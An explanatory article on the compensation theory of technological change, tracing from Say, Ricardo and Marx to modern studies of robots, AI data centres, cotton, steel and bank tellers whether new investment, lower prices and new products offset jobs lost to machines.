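# The compensation theory of technological change: how new products, lower prices and new work can offset jobs lost to machines

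## What the compensation theory says and where it came from

The compensation theory is the claim that when a technology saves labour, the market's own responses create enough jobs to replace those lost. Economists first argued over it in the early decades of factory industry and have returned to it whenever technology changed quickly, most recently with industrial robots and artificial intelligence. Even its most confident supporters granted that machines put people out of work. The dispute is about whether other work appears afterwards, how much, how soon and for whom.

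Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers who make 100,000 units a year, and each unit sells at a price of 1. The firms pay out all their revenue as wages, so each worker earns 100 a year. Then a new method raises output per worker by 25 percent, from 100 units to 125. If output stays at 100,000 units, the industry now needs only 800 workers. (A 25 percent rise in output per worker is a 20 percent fall in labour per unit, so 200 jobs go, not 250.) The loss of those 200 jobs is the direct effect. The rest of the theory concerns indirect responses, meaning what buyers, owners and workers do because production has become cheaper, and whether these responses create 200 jobs somewhere in the economy.

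### Seven channels

Economists have proposed these routes by which the work might come back:

- New machines: the firms that supply the equipment hire people to build it.
- New investment: the innovating firms earn extra profit for a while and spend it on expanding production, which takes labour.
- Lower prices: competition turns lower costs into lower prices, customers buy more, and the industry needs more workers to supply them.
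- Higher incomes: workers who win part of the saving as higher pay spend it, and the businesses they spend it at hire.
- Lower wages: people who have lost their jobs compete for the remaining ones, pay falls, and employers return to methods that use more labour.
- New products: technical progress also yields goods and services that did not exist before, and somebody has to make them.
- New tasks: kinds of work appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

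Except for new tasks, the list follows the economist Marco Vivarelli's *Innovation and Employment* (2007), which surveys two centuries of debate and some decades of empirical research. The new tasks come from a more recent model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In *New Technologies and Employment* (2025), Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz regard this model as a simplified revival of the old theory.

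The effects of the channels cannot simply be added together, because several of them draw on the same saving. In the example, making the old output at the old wage now costs 80,000 instead of 100,000. The 20,000 saved can go to buyers through a lower price of 0.80, to the owners as profit, or to the remaining 800 workers, whose pay would rise to 125. These groups can share the saving, but each unit of money goes to only one of them. The 200 dismissed workers lose the same 20,000 in wages, so their spending power falls by as much as everyone else's rises. The two wage channels also conflict, since one needs pay to rise and the other needs it to fall. New products differ from the other channels because they are a separate form of technical progress, which happens alongside the labour-saving kind and need not be a response to it.

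Vivarelli concluded in 2007 that compensation is always at work, but that nobody can assume in advance that it will make up for all the dismissed workers. Eighteen years later, with studies of robots and AI added to the evidence, Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz reached the same conclusion. Because the two surveys share an author, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent authors would be. The later survey also allows that the offset may be total, partial or nil, depending on the market and its institutions, so "always" describes a tendency more than a result. The channels through which compensation works depend on conditions that often don't hold. Prices fall only if competitors force them down. Firms invest their profits, and customers and businesses spend, only if they are fairly confident about the future. Lower wages bring back labour-intensive methods only where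 workers can readily replace machines.

### From Say to Keynes

Early nineteenth-century economists were mostly confident that machines would benefit workers in the end. In *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say admitted that a new machine puts some people out of work, and he called machinery "clearly objectionable" in so far as it does. But he argued that the harm passes because machines come into use slowly, someone has to build them, and the product becomes cheaper for everybody, including the workers who used to make it. "The ultimate effect is wholly in its favour," he wrote. One of his examples was the printing press. He reckoned that one printer did the work of two hundred copyists, so 199 in every 200 copyists lost their occupation. Yet cheap books sold so well that there were soon more printers than there had ever been copyists.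 He thought, without a count to back it up, that the whole book trade, from type-founders to booksellers, probably employed a hundred times as many people as before.

In England, David Ricardo recalled in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that he had held much the same opinion, but in a chapter he added in 1821 he withdrew it as far as workers were concerned. The theory is a collection of arguments, some older than this one and others much newer. Vivarelli traces the argument about lower prices to James Steuart in 1767, the argument about lower wages to Knut Wicksell at the start of the twentieth century, and the argument about higher incomes to followers of Keynes, among them Luigi Pasinetti in 1981.

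The theory's name came from an opponent, Karl Marx. In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he wrote that James Mill, John Ramsay McCulloch, Robert Torrens, Nassau Senior and John Stuart Mill all held that machinery necessarily frees enough capital to employ "the same identical workmen" it displaces. This claim is much stronger than anything in Say's chapter, where new jobs may go to different people. John Stuart Mill is also an odd inclusion, because Vivarelli cites him among the early critics, who noticed that dismissed workers stop buying things. Marx rejected the theory but accepted that machinery can increase employment in other industries and create new ones.

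The other lasting term is "technological unemployment", which John Maynard Keynes (1930) did much to popularise in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He defined it as unemployment caused by the discovery of ways to save labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

Keynes's definition compares two speeds, which has a consequence he did not dwell on. Unemployment can persist even if compensation is complete for each wave of machines and everyone displaced eventually finds another job. Suppose that new methods put 200 people out of work every year, and that each of them needs two years to find another job. Then 400 people are out of work at any given moment. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz make the general point that because firms keep introducing labour-saving methods, delay alone is enough to leave some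 permanent unemployment.

### Process innovation and product innovation

The example above is a process innovation, a new way of making an existing product, usually with less labour per unit. A product innovation is a new or much improved good or service. Economists expect the two to have opposite direct effects on employment, and much of the evidence depends on distinguishing between them.

Product and process innovations can be hard to separate, because one invention can be both. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz give the example of an AI algorithm. It is a new product for the company that develops it, which may hire data scientists to work on it. A bank that buys the algorithm uses it as a new process and may need fewer clerks. Robots and most other machines are also both, so the sellers and buyers of a technology can honestly give contradictory accounts of its effect on jobs.

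The distinction also roughly matches how firms get new technology. Research and development leads mainly to new products, and large high-technology firms do most of the formal research and development. Smaller firms in traditional industries more often improve their technology by buying new equipment, which leads mainly to new processes. Economists call this embodied technological change because the progress is built into the machine.

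Official statistics use wider categories than the theory does. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, a common guide for statistical offices, defines a process innovation as any significantly different way of carrying out a business function, from production and delivery to marketing and administration. A new method of setting prices counts even if it saves no labour. So does a technique that other firms have used for years, if it is new to the firm adopting it. A single innovation can also be both a product and a process innovation. So when a study finds that "process innovators" did not cut jobs, part of the reason may be that many of them introduced nothing labour-saving. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz also criticise studies that record process innovation only as a yes or no, because this hides how large the change was.

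### Firms, industries and whole economies

Suppose the 1,000 workers in the example belong to ten firms, each with 100 workers making 10,000 units. One firm adopts the new method, undercuts the others and expands to 15,000 units. At 125 units per worker, it employs 120 people, 20 more than before. If customers still buy 100,000 units in all, the other nine firms sell 5,000 fewer units and employ 50 fewer workers. Employment in the industry drops from 1,000 to 970.

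| | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating firm | 100 | 120 |
| Nine competitors | 900 | 850 |
| Whole industry | 1,000 | 970 |

Firm-level studies tend to find that innovators hire. But a firm can grow at its competitors' expense and add no jobs to the industry, which economists call business stealing. A researcher who looked only at that firm would report that the technology created jobs. Vivarelli cites Greenan and Guellec's (2000) study of French manufacturing between 1986 and 1990, in which firms that introduced new products or processes gained jobs. At the sector level, only product innovation increased employment. Process innovation reduced it overall because competitors lost more jobs than the innovators gained. In the journal version of their survey, Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2026) warn that an employment effect observed in firms may change, or even reverse,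 in the industry or the economy.

Industry figures can also mislead in either direction. They leave out people who build the machines in other industries and people who find work because customers spend their savings elsewhere. The results also depend on the industry chosen. Vivarelli reports mostly negative effects on jobs in European manufacturing, positive effects in the most innovative, knowledge-intensive services, and negative effects in finance, trade and transport.

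The compensation theory is a claim about the whole economy, because jobs lost in one place may be offset by jobs gained in another. The evidence is weakest at that level. Nobody has a good measure of technical change for an entire country, and employment also changes with the business cycle, labour law and working hours. Researchers can follow single firms far more precisely, but those studies leave out gains and losses elsewhere in the economy.

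### What would count as full compensation

Used without qualification, "full compensation" means that paid work in the whole economy, relative to the working-age population, ends up no lower than it would have been without the innovation. The definition accounts for population because a growing population needs more jobs to keep the same share of people employed. It uses an economy without the innovation as the baseline because a country can add jobs during rapid automation for unrelated reasons. Nobody can observe that baseline, which is the source of much of the disagreement among economists.

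"Paid work" can be measured in jobs or in hours. Pianta and Vivarelli, in *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization*, argue for total hours, the number of workers multiplied by the time each one works. Suppose the industry's 1,000 employees used to work 40 hours a week. After the change it needs only 32,000 hours a week, which it could get from 800 people working 40 hours or 1,000 people working 32. If it kept all 1,000, a count of jobs would show no effect, although the industry would be using a fifth less labour. Pianta and Vivarelli treat the long decline in working time as a separate trend that has to be removed from the calculation. That seems a little too strict, since people may choose to take part of a productivity gain as free time. Keynes hoped they would, and imagined three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week as a way of sharing out the remaining work. In that future, compensation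 might look complete when measured in jobs but very small when measured in hours.

The unemployment rate is a worse guide than either. If the 200 dismissed workers retire early or give up looking for work, the rate may not rise even though their jobs are gone. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to machines, such as a large generation leaving school.

Measuring by total pay gives yet another answer. The industry started with a wage bill of 100,000. If 800 workers now earn 125 each, the wage bill is still 100,000, but there are 200 fewer jobs. If all 1,000 people have work somewhere at 80 each, employment has fully recovered, but total pay has fallen by a fifth. These outcomes affect livelihoods differently, and an employment count cannot distinguish the second from a recovery in both jobs and pay.

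These are all totals, and a total can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not. Say's hundredfold growth of the book trade doesn't show what happened to the copyists. In Normandy, where hand spinners had destroyed the new spinning machines in 1789, he wrote that most of the spinners eventually found employment in the new establishments, but he gave no figures and did not mention how long it took or what they earned. Marx thought that what happened to the displaced workers was the measure that counted. He imagined a carpet manufacturer replacing half his workmen with machinery, which gave work to additional mechanics who built it, and asked, "can that be called compensation to the carpet-makers, thrown on the streets?" Each new mechanic's job offsets one lost carpet-making job in a national count, but it helps a carpet-maker only if he can become a mechanic.

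## Jobs from building the machines and reinvesting the profits

Two of the oldest arguments for compensation are that building new machines creates jobs, and that owners create jobs when they invest the extra profit the machines bring. Piva and Vivarelli (2017), in *Technological Change and Employment*, trace the first argument to Say and the second to Ricardo. However, the chapter in which Ricardo explained how profits create work also contains the best-known example of a machine destroying it.

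### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who runs a farm and manufactures necessities. He has £7,000 in fixed capital, meaning buildings and tools, and £13,000 in circulating capital, the stock of food and other necessities he pays his workers with. In an ordinary year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. The owner consumes £2,000, his 10 percent profit on his capital, and uses the remaining £13,000 to pay the next year's wages.

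One year the owner sets half of the men to building a machine. Nobody loses a job that year, and he pays £13,000 in wages as usual. But the workers produce only £7,500 of necessities, along with a machine worth £7,500. After the owner takes his £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
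| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner still has £20,000 of capital and makes £2,000 a year. But if wages stay the same, which Wicksell later disputed, he can employ only 42 people for every 100 he employed before. Ricardo called everything the workers make in a year the gross produce, and what remains for profit and rent the net produce. Employment depends on the gross produce, while the owner cares about the net. Ricardo wrote that he had been wrong to suppose that whenever a society's net income grew, its gross income would grow too.

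Output falls by half in the example, which is odd after a technical improvement. It falls because the owner pays for the machine out of the wage fund instead of new savings. Piva and Vivarelli report that Paul Samuelson proved mathematically in the late 1980s that such a case can occur, but they consider it extremely unlikely in practice. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt the example with modern production theory and identified two sets of assumptions under which it makes sense. The logic is sound, so the example refutes the claim that compensation must happen, but the case is too special to show much about how often compensation fails.

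Ricardo wrote that replacing human labour with machinery is "often very injurious" to labourers, but he also gave reasons to expect a milder outcome than the one in his example. He explained that he had supposed a sudden discovery to make the principle clear, whereas real discoveries come gradually and mostly affect where people invest newly saved capital. He also expected later saving to bring the displaced workers back into employment. Machinery makes goods cheaper, so the owner's £2,000 buys more. The owner can live as well as before and save the difference, and he employs more people with every increase in his capital. These savings recur every year, and Ricardo thought they would "soon" exceed the income the machine had destroyed.

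Ricardo did not say how long "soon" was, but his example allows a rough calculation. Suppose that profit stays at 10 percent and the owner saves half of it. If he spends all his new capital on wages, the wage fund returns to £13,000 after six to seven years. If he divides the new capital as he now divides the old, with £5,500 of every £20,000 going to wages, the recovery takes almost eighteen years, a large part of a working life. Ricardo expected something closer to the slower recovery, since he thought that an increasing share of new capital would go into machines and that demand for labour would therefore grow more slowly than capital. The calculation assumes that no further machines replace workers in the meantime.

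### Marx on capital tied up in the machine

Marx used his example of a carpet factory to answer the claim that a machine frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. The manufacturer employs 100 people at £30 a year each and spends another £3,000 on raw material. He then dismisses 50 workers and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on machinery. His total outlay is still £6,000. No money has been freed to hire anyone, because what paid the 50 workers is now "locked up" in the machinery. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would pay about 16 of the 50, and fewer in practice, since some of the money would have to buy materials for them to work on.

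This argument is a good answer to the claim that the same capital re-employs the same people, but it is weaker as an account of later years. Carpet machinery that lasts ten years costs about £150 a year, ignoring interest, and saves £1,500 a year in wages. In each later year, the remaining £1,350 or so goes to the manufacturer as profit or to his customers through lower prices, and whoever receives it can spend or invest it. Marx allowed for something like this when he wrote that displaced workers could find other employment, but only through "a new and additional capital that is seeking investment". He and Ricardo agreed that the new jobs have to come from fresh saving. Those jobs therefore depend on how much owners save, what they buy with their savings and how long they wait.

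### How many people it takes to build a machine

Part of the £1,500 in the carpet example pays the mechanics who made the machinery. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, Marx estimates the number of such workers using an example from Ricardo's own book. A machine costs £5,000, lasts one year and does the work of 100 men who earn £50 each. Paying 100 men £50 each to build it would leave its maker no profit, so Ricardo supposed that he employed 85. Marx thought even 85 was too many, because the maker also has to pay for raw material and for wear on his own equipment.

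Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz object more generally that firms buy a machine only if the labour that goes into making it costs less than the labour it displaces. The argument is strong but has limits. A complete count has to include the miners and foundry workers who produce the raw material, although total wages still come to less than the machine's price because each supplier takes a profit. The comparison is also between wage costs, which correspond to numbers of workers only if both groups earn the same. A £5,000 machine could contain the work of 150 people if they earned £30 each. Unequal pay matters when a rich country buys its equipment from a poorer one. Finally, the argument assumes that output stays the same. In Marx's example, power looms produce 400,000 yards of cloth where hand weavers had made 100,000, so they need four times as much raw material. He acknowledged that the English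 factory system had enormously increased the number of people working in coal and metal mines. But those extra jobs depend on customers buying the extra cloth.

Timing also complicates the count, because builders do their work at the start and the machine displaces people for as long as it runs. Suppose that 60 people need a year to build one machine, which then does the work of ten people for ten years. Building it takes 60 years of work, and using it saves 100. An industry with room for ten such machines buys one a year. In the first year, 60 people are building and ten have lost their jobs. By the sixth year, 60 people have lost their jobs, as many as are building. From the tenth year onwards, 100 people are out of their old jobs, while 60 build replacements for the machines that wear out. Anyone who counted jobs in the third year would find 30 more than before and might conclude that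 the technology creates employment. Marx made the related point that machinery doesn't need renewing until it is worn out, so the mechanics who build it stay busy only if one manufacturer after another mechanises.

The 60 machine-building jobs are not secure either, because labour-saving methods spread to the machine-makers. If their output per worker doubles, 30 people can do the same work. *Embodied and disembodied technological change* (Dosi, Piva and colleagues, 2019) mentions robots that help to build machinery.

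Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz think the most important objection is that firms usually buy new machines to replace old ones, in which case they see no compensation. In the example, suppose each replacement does the work of 15 people where the old machine did the work of ten. Five more people lose their jobs, and the machine-makers, who were going to build a replacement anyway, hire nobody. This slightly overstates the objection, because if fast technical progress leads firms to scrap machines after five years instead of ten, the machine-makers get twice as many orders. Still, few economists now rely on this channel. Piva and Vivarelli name John Hicks, writing in 1973, as one of the exceptions.

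### When profits become new jobs

The investment channel involves larger sums. Suppose the owners in the 1,000-worker industry described earlier keep the whole yearly saving of 20,000 as profit. If they spent all of it on wages, they could rehire all 200 dismissed workers for a year.

But new jobs usually need equipment as well. If each one requires 300 for machinery on top of the first year's pay of 100, the 20,000 creates 50 jobs. Part of the 300 becomes wages for machine-builders, so the total is somewhat higher. If the owners choose a more automated plant that needs 900 of machinery per job, they create 20. And if they spend the money on converting another factory to the labour-saving method, the investment adds to the number of workers who need new jobs.

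Whether owners invest their profits depends on how much they expect to sell. An industry that has just cut its workforce by a fifth because it can make the same output with fewer people has no obvious reason to build more capacity, so the profits have to be invested in another industry with better prospects. Piva and Vivarelli follow Keynes in arguing that pessimistic firms will postpone investment even when they have the profits to fund it. Dosi and colleagues add that firms increasingly put profits into financial assets rather than equipment. Competition also affects investment, because strong rivals soon force prices down, which helps customers but leaves little profit to invest, while a firm without strong rivals keeps its profit for longer but has less need to expand.

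### Evidence from European industries

Investment in a given year often both replaces worn-out equipment and adds new capacity, and only the new capacity is supposed to create work. Dosi and colleagues tried to separate the two using OECD figures for 41 industries in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2016. They divided the industries into those that mainly develop new technology, such as machinery, electronics and software, and those that mainly buy it, such as food, textiles, cars, shops and banks. For the buyers, they counted investment as replacement up to the amount by which the industry's existing equipment lost value that year, and anything above that as expansion. If an industry's equipment lost 100 in value and it invested 120, they would count 100 as replacement and 20 as expansion.

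They then estimated how employment responded a year later, holding output and labour costs constant. In their preferred estimate, 10 percent more replacement investment went with about 0.6 percent fewer employees. Ten percent more expansionary investment went with only about 0.05 percent more employees, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. In the industries that develop technology, 10 percent more spending on research and development went with about 0.1 percent more employees, again with weak statistical support.

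These numbers suggest that investment's job-destroying effect is much stronger than its job-creating effect, but there are reasons for caution. The replacement effect shrank to almost nothing when Dosi and colleagues used a simpler statistical method that compares each industry with itself over time. They called the effect "statistically less robust" in the abstract of a 2019 working paper, but "highly significant" in the abstract of the article published in 2021. Their measure of replacement is also indirect. It comes from depreciation in the accounts, which they warn can reflect tax rules as well as actual scrapping. Depreciation will also be high in any industry that already owns a lot of equipment.

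A more basic problem is that the estimates hold output constant. Expansionary investment is supposed to create jobs by raising output, so much of its effect would not appear in the 0.05 percent figure. In the same estimates, a 10 percent increase in output was associated with almost 1 percent more employees. The authors caution that they could not fully account for demand, and that the period included the recession after 2008, when firms were restructuring heavily.

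In the journal version of their study, published in 2018, Piva and Vivarelli used similar data for 11 European countries from 1998 to 2011, but did not separate replacement from expansion. Ten percent more investment was associated with about 0.1 percent fewer employees, and 10 percent more research and development with about 0.05 percent more. The negative link with investment came from low-technology industries. The link was positive in medium-technology industries, and there was no clear effect in high-technology industries. Because the two studies share authors, a data source and many of the same years, they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. The balance between expanding production and saving labour may also have been different in the past. Piva and Vivarelli cite Clark's work on British manufacturing, which found that investment mainly expanded production until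 the mid-1960s and mainly saved labour afterwards.

None of these studies can track profits that leave one industry and create jobs in another. That requires an economy-wide model, such as the one Vivarelli built in 1995. At most, these studies show that industries which renew their equipment do not seem to regain the lost jobs themselves.

### AI data centres

Both channels are now visible in the construction of data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), capital investment by five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and should exceed $800 billion in 2026. That is more than the cash these companies earn from their operations, so they have turned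 to leases, joint ventures and borrowing. Ricardo described owners who save the gains from a machine and then invest them, whereas these investors are spending money before the gains they expect from AI have arrived.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how spending on data centres and their equipment had affected GDP and unemployment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman estimated that the increase had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. The effect was small mainly because most of the money goes on imports. He assumed that foreign suppliers provide about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction, or 75 percent overall.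 He noted that trade data point to an even higher share.

Ricardo argued that a country should welcome machinery because capital employed at home always creates some demand for labour there, if only to make the machines. Imported chips and servers weaken that argument, since the people who make them live elsewhere. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) describes the same trade as a source of growth for the countries that export the equipment. A worldwide count of machine-building jobs would therefore be more favourable than an American one, but jobs abroad do little to help an American who loses a job to AI.

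A tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate is about 170,000 people in a US labour force of roughly 170 million. The above-trend spending comes to some $440 billion a year, or around $2.5 million per person. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.1 is rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from under $2 million to about $5 million. It is also a net figure, which accounts for jobs displaced elsewhere. Furman points out that the US economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates and holds back other investment. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22 percent. Furman does not attribute all of that to data centres, but some of the electricians and builders who work on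 them would probably have been working on something else.

Direct counts of the people who build and operate AI data centres are hard to find, and the local figures are in dispute. Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, reports critics' complaints that promoters exaggerate the jobs and tax revenue a site will bring. Construction costs give some idea of where the work is. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of a campus that draws one gigawatt of power at about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The remaining third, about $14 billion, pays for the property and its power supply, which must account for most of the local construction work. That work ends when the campus opens, but builders may well find other campuses to work on for some years, since Van Nieuwerburgh projects investment averaging 3.6 percent of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The chips will also need replacing,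 perhaps quickly, but most of those orders will go abroad.

Continued building also depends on investors staying confident. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the related gains in share prices disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. So far there has been little displacement for the building work to offset. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper whose analysis dates mostly from June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed. That resembles the early years of the ten-machine example, when the builders are already at work and the machines have replaced few people.

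## Lower prices and the response of demand

If competitors undercut the owners in the 1,000-worker industry, the yearly saving of 20,000 goes to customers through a lower price instead of to the owners as profit. Customers then buy more, and the industry needs workers to meet the extra demand. It may end up with more or fewer workers than it started with, depending on how much more customers buy.

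### When an industry gains jobs from its own productivity

An industry's employment is its output divided by its output per worker, so it gains jobs only if sales grow faster than output per worker. Pass-through and the price elasticity of demand determine whether they do. Pass-through is the share of a cost reduction that reaches buyers as a lower price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

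Suppose output per worker rises by 1 percent. If wages stay the same and labour is the only cost, each unit becomes about 1 percent cheaper to make. The price falls by 1 percent times the pass-through, and sales rise by that amount times the elasticity. But each unit now takes 1 percent less labour, which has to come off the total:

change in employment = (pass-through × price elasticity − 1) × growth in output per worker

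James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) derives the result for full pass-through, where firms pass all their cost savings on to buyers as lower prices. The industry then gains jobs if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and loses them if it is below 1.

The formula is exact only for small changes, so a rise of 25 percent has to be compounded. For the running example, that gives these results:

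| Price elasticity | Pass-through | New price | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | full | 0.80 | 111,800 | 894 |
| 1 | full | 0.80 | 125,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | full | 0.80 | 156,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | half | 0.89 | 125,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, customers respond to price as strongly as in the row above, but the owners keep part of the saving and make a profit of about 11,800. The 250 extra jobs appear only if the owners invest that profit in something that needs workers.

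The original figure of 200 lost jobs corresponds to an elasticity of zero, where customers buy no more however far the price falls. Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the lump of labour fallacy, and Kapeliushnikov, in *The phantom of technological unemployment*, accuses most of today's pessimists about technology of committing it. The accusation is fair against anyone who expects jobs to fall by the full amount of labour saved. But an industry can still lose jobs when lower prices raise demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, it loses 106 of its 1,000 jobs.

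The assumption that labour is the only cost makes the condition look easier to meet than it usually is. Suppose wages are 40 percent of costs, and materials and equipment are the rest. A 25 percent rise in output per worker then cuts the cost of a unit by only 8 percent, and the elasticity of demand must be about 2.7 for the industry to keep all its workers. The price also falls less if the remaining workers win higher pay.

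The formula also assumes that people still do part of the work. If machines do all of it, extra sales create no jobs in that work, however elastic demand is. Complete automation of an occupation was rare in the past. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation.

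### What weakens the response

Market power reduces pass-through because, as Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz point out, a few dominant firms may keep some or all of a cost saving. The effect on employment also depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 4, a quarter of the saving has to reach customers for employment to hold steady, while at 0.5 some jobs are lost even with full pass-through.

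Pessimism lowers the elasticity of demand, at least for a time. A builder who expects a recession will not start a new warehouse just because steel has become cheaper. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 in the first few years and 2 once confidence returns. The industry in the example would shrink to 894 workers before growing to 1,250, and by then some of the people it dismissed would have moved or retired.

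Calvino and Virgillito (2016), in *The Innovation-Employment nexus*, argue that lower prices have to make up for the spending that disappears when people lose their jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, the 106 dismissed workers lose about 10,600 a year in wages, and customers have the same amount more to spend in other industries. Total spending therefore stays the same only if customers soon spend all of it. The workers have to cut back immediately, but customers may save some of the money. Calvino and Virgillito conclude that lower prices can offset job losses only if demand is elastic, markets are not oligopolies, and the products matter in workers' own budgets. Cheaper bread, for example, leaves a working family with more to spend on other things.

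### Cotton, steel and cars

A market can also run out of unmet demand. Bessen thinks this explains why three American industries gained jobs for decades while output per worker rose quickly, then lost jobs as it kept rising. In cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), power looms automated 98 percent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers increased. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

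Bessen assembled long historical series for cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles. He measured output in physical units (yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, cars and trucks), added net imports and divided by population to get consumption per person. He then estimated how consumption changed as output per hour of work rose. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying the formula to his estimates, assuming full pass-through.

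| | Elasticity at start | Elasticity at end | Effect on jobs of 1% more output per worker, at start | Same, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +1.13% | −0.98% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +2.49% | −0.84% |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +5.77% | −0.85% |

His explanation starts from an idea that Jules Dupuit published in 1844. People have many uses for a product and value some of them much more than others. Someone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy cotton curtains only if cloth is cheap. Suppose people have uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10 a yard. At a price of 8, they buy only the 20 yards that are worth more than 8 to them, and spend 160. At 5 they buy 50 yards and spend 250. At 2 they buy 80 yards and spend 160, and at 1 they buy 90 yards and spend 90.

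If all the revenue goes to wages and the wage stays the same, employment rises and falls with total spending. As the price falls from 8 to 5, employment grows by more than half. It returns to its original level when the price reaches 2, and at 1 it is little more than half that level. Neither the technology nor people's tastes have changed. The early price cuts brought in many new uses, but by the end few were left to add. Bessen proves that several common distributions of values produce the same turning point, with an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

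Bessen's curves account for over 98 percent of the variation in consumption, but a smooth curve easily fits two series that both rise for most of a century. The elasticities are more doubtful, and in 2019 he called them "very rough estimates". He had no suitable price series for motor vehicles, so the figure of 6.77 depends on the assumption that prices fell in line with labour per vehicle. Strong demand may also have affected productivity, which would bias the estimates, and his statistical tests for this problem were borderline for cotton and vehicles. He replied that he wanted accurate predictions rather than unbiased coefficients, which is a better defence of his employment curves than of the elasticities.

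Rising incomes are another possible explanation. Bessen uses productivity as a proxy for wages relative to prices. That ratio rises both when cloth gets cheaper and when people earn more, so his estimates cannot cleanly separate the two effects. He argues that prices mattered more because they changed more. From 1810 to 2011, real US income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose over eight hundredfold. Sales also took off after particular inventions: the power loom reached American mills in 1814, US steelmakers adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. Gradually rising incomes would not explain that timing. Population growth is harder to dismiss. Bessen's employment predictions multiply demand per person by population, and the US population grew roughly fourteenfold in the nineteenth century, so cotton mills could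 have added workers even with an elasticity below 1.

The three histories also leave out jobs that disappeared in rival industries. American production of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. Some of the new jobs in car factories therefore replaced jobs in carriage works, just as an innovating firm takes business from its competitors.

Trade explains part of the later decline. Bessen compared the actual job losses with those his model predicts from productivity and demand alone. Between 1950 and 2011, productivity and demand accounted for 71 percent of the 334,000 production jobs lost in textiles and 80 percent of the 450,000 lost in steel. But they explained only about a third of the textile losses after 1995. Imports of cloth were still modest then, but the mills were losing their customers because Americans increasingly bought clothes sewn abroad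 from foreign cloth.

If demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Bessen tested this with US data from 1984 to 2007, measuring computer use as the share of work done by people who used a computer. Computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 percent of jobs a year in the average manufacturing industry and a gain of about 1 percent a year in other industries. When he controlled for permanent differences between industries, both effects became negative, but the gap between them remained. The evidence is therefore much stronger for his claim that manufacturing is different than for the idea that computers created jobs in services.

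### Cash machines and bank tellers

The best-known modern example of the price channel is the bank teller. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that the number of machines grew from 31 per million people in 1975 to 1,135 per million in 2000. The number of tellers did not fall, even though a transaction cost 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller.

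Bessen gave two reasons. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, since the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 percent. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because banks wanted people who could get to know customers and sell them other services.

By his figures, new branches nearly made up for the cuts in tellers at each branch. The average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of urban branches rose 43 percent, which would leave about 7 percent fewer tellers. His national count shows no such loss, so the urban averages presumably miss some of the growth. The machines were not the only reason for the new branches. Banks were also opening them to win market share from one another, and Oks quotes the economist David Autor, who noted that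 a wave of deregulation had encouraged them too.

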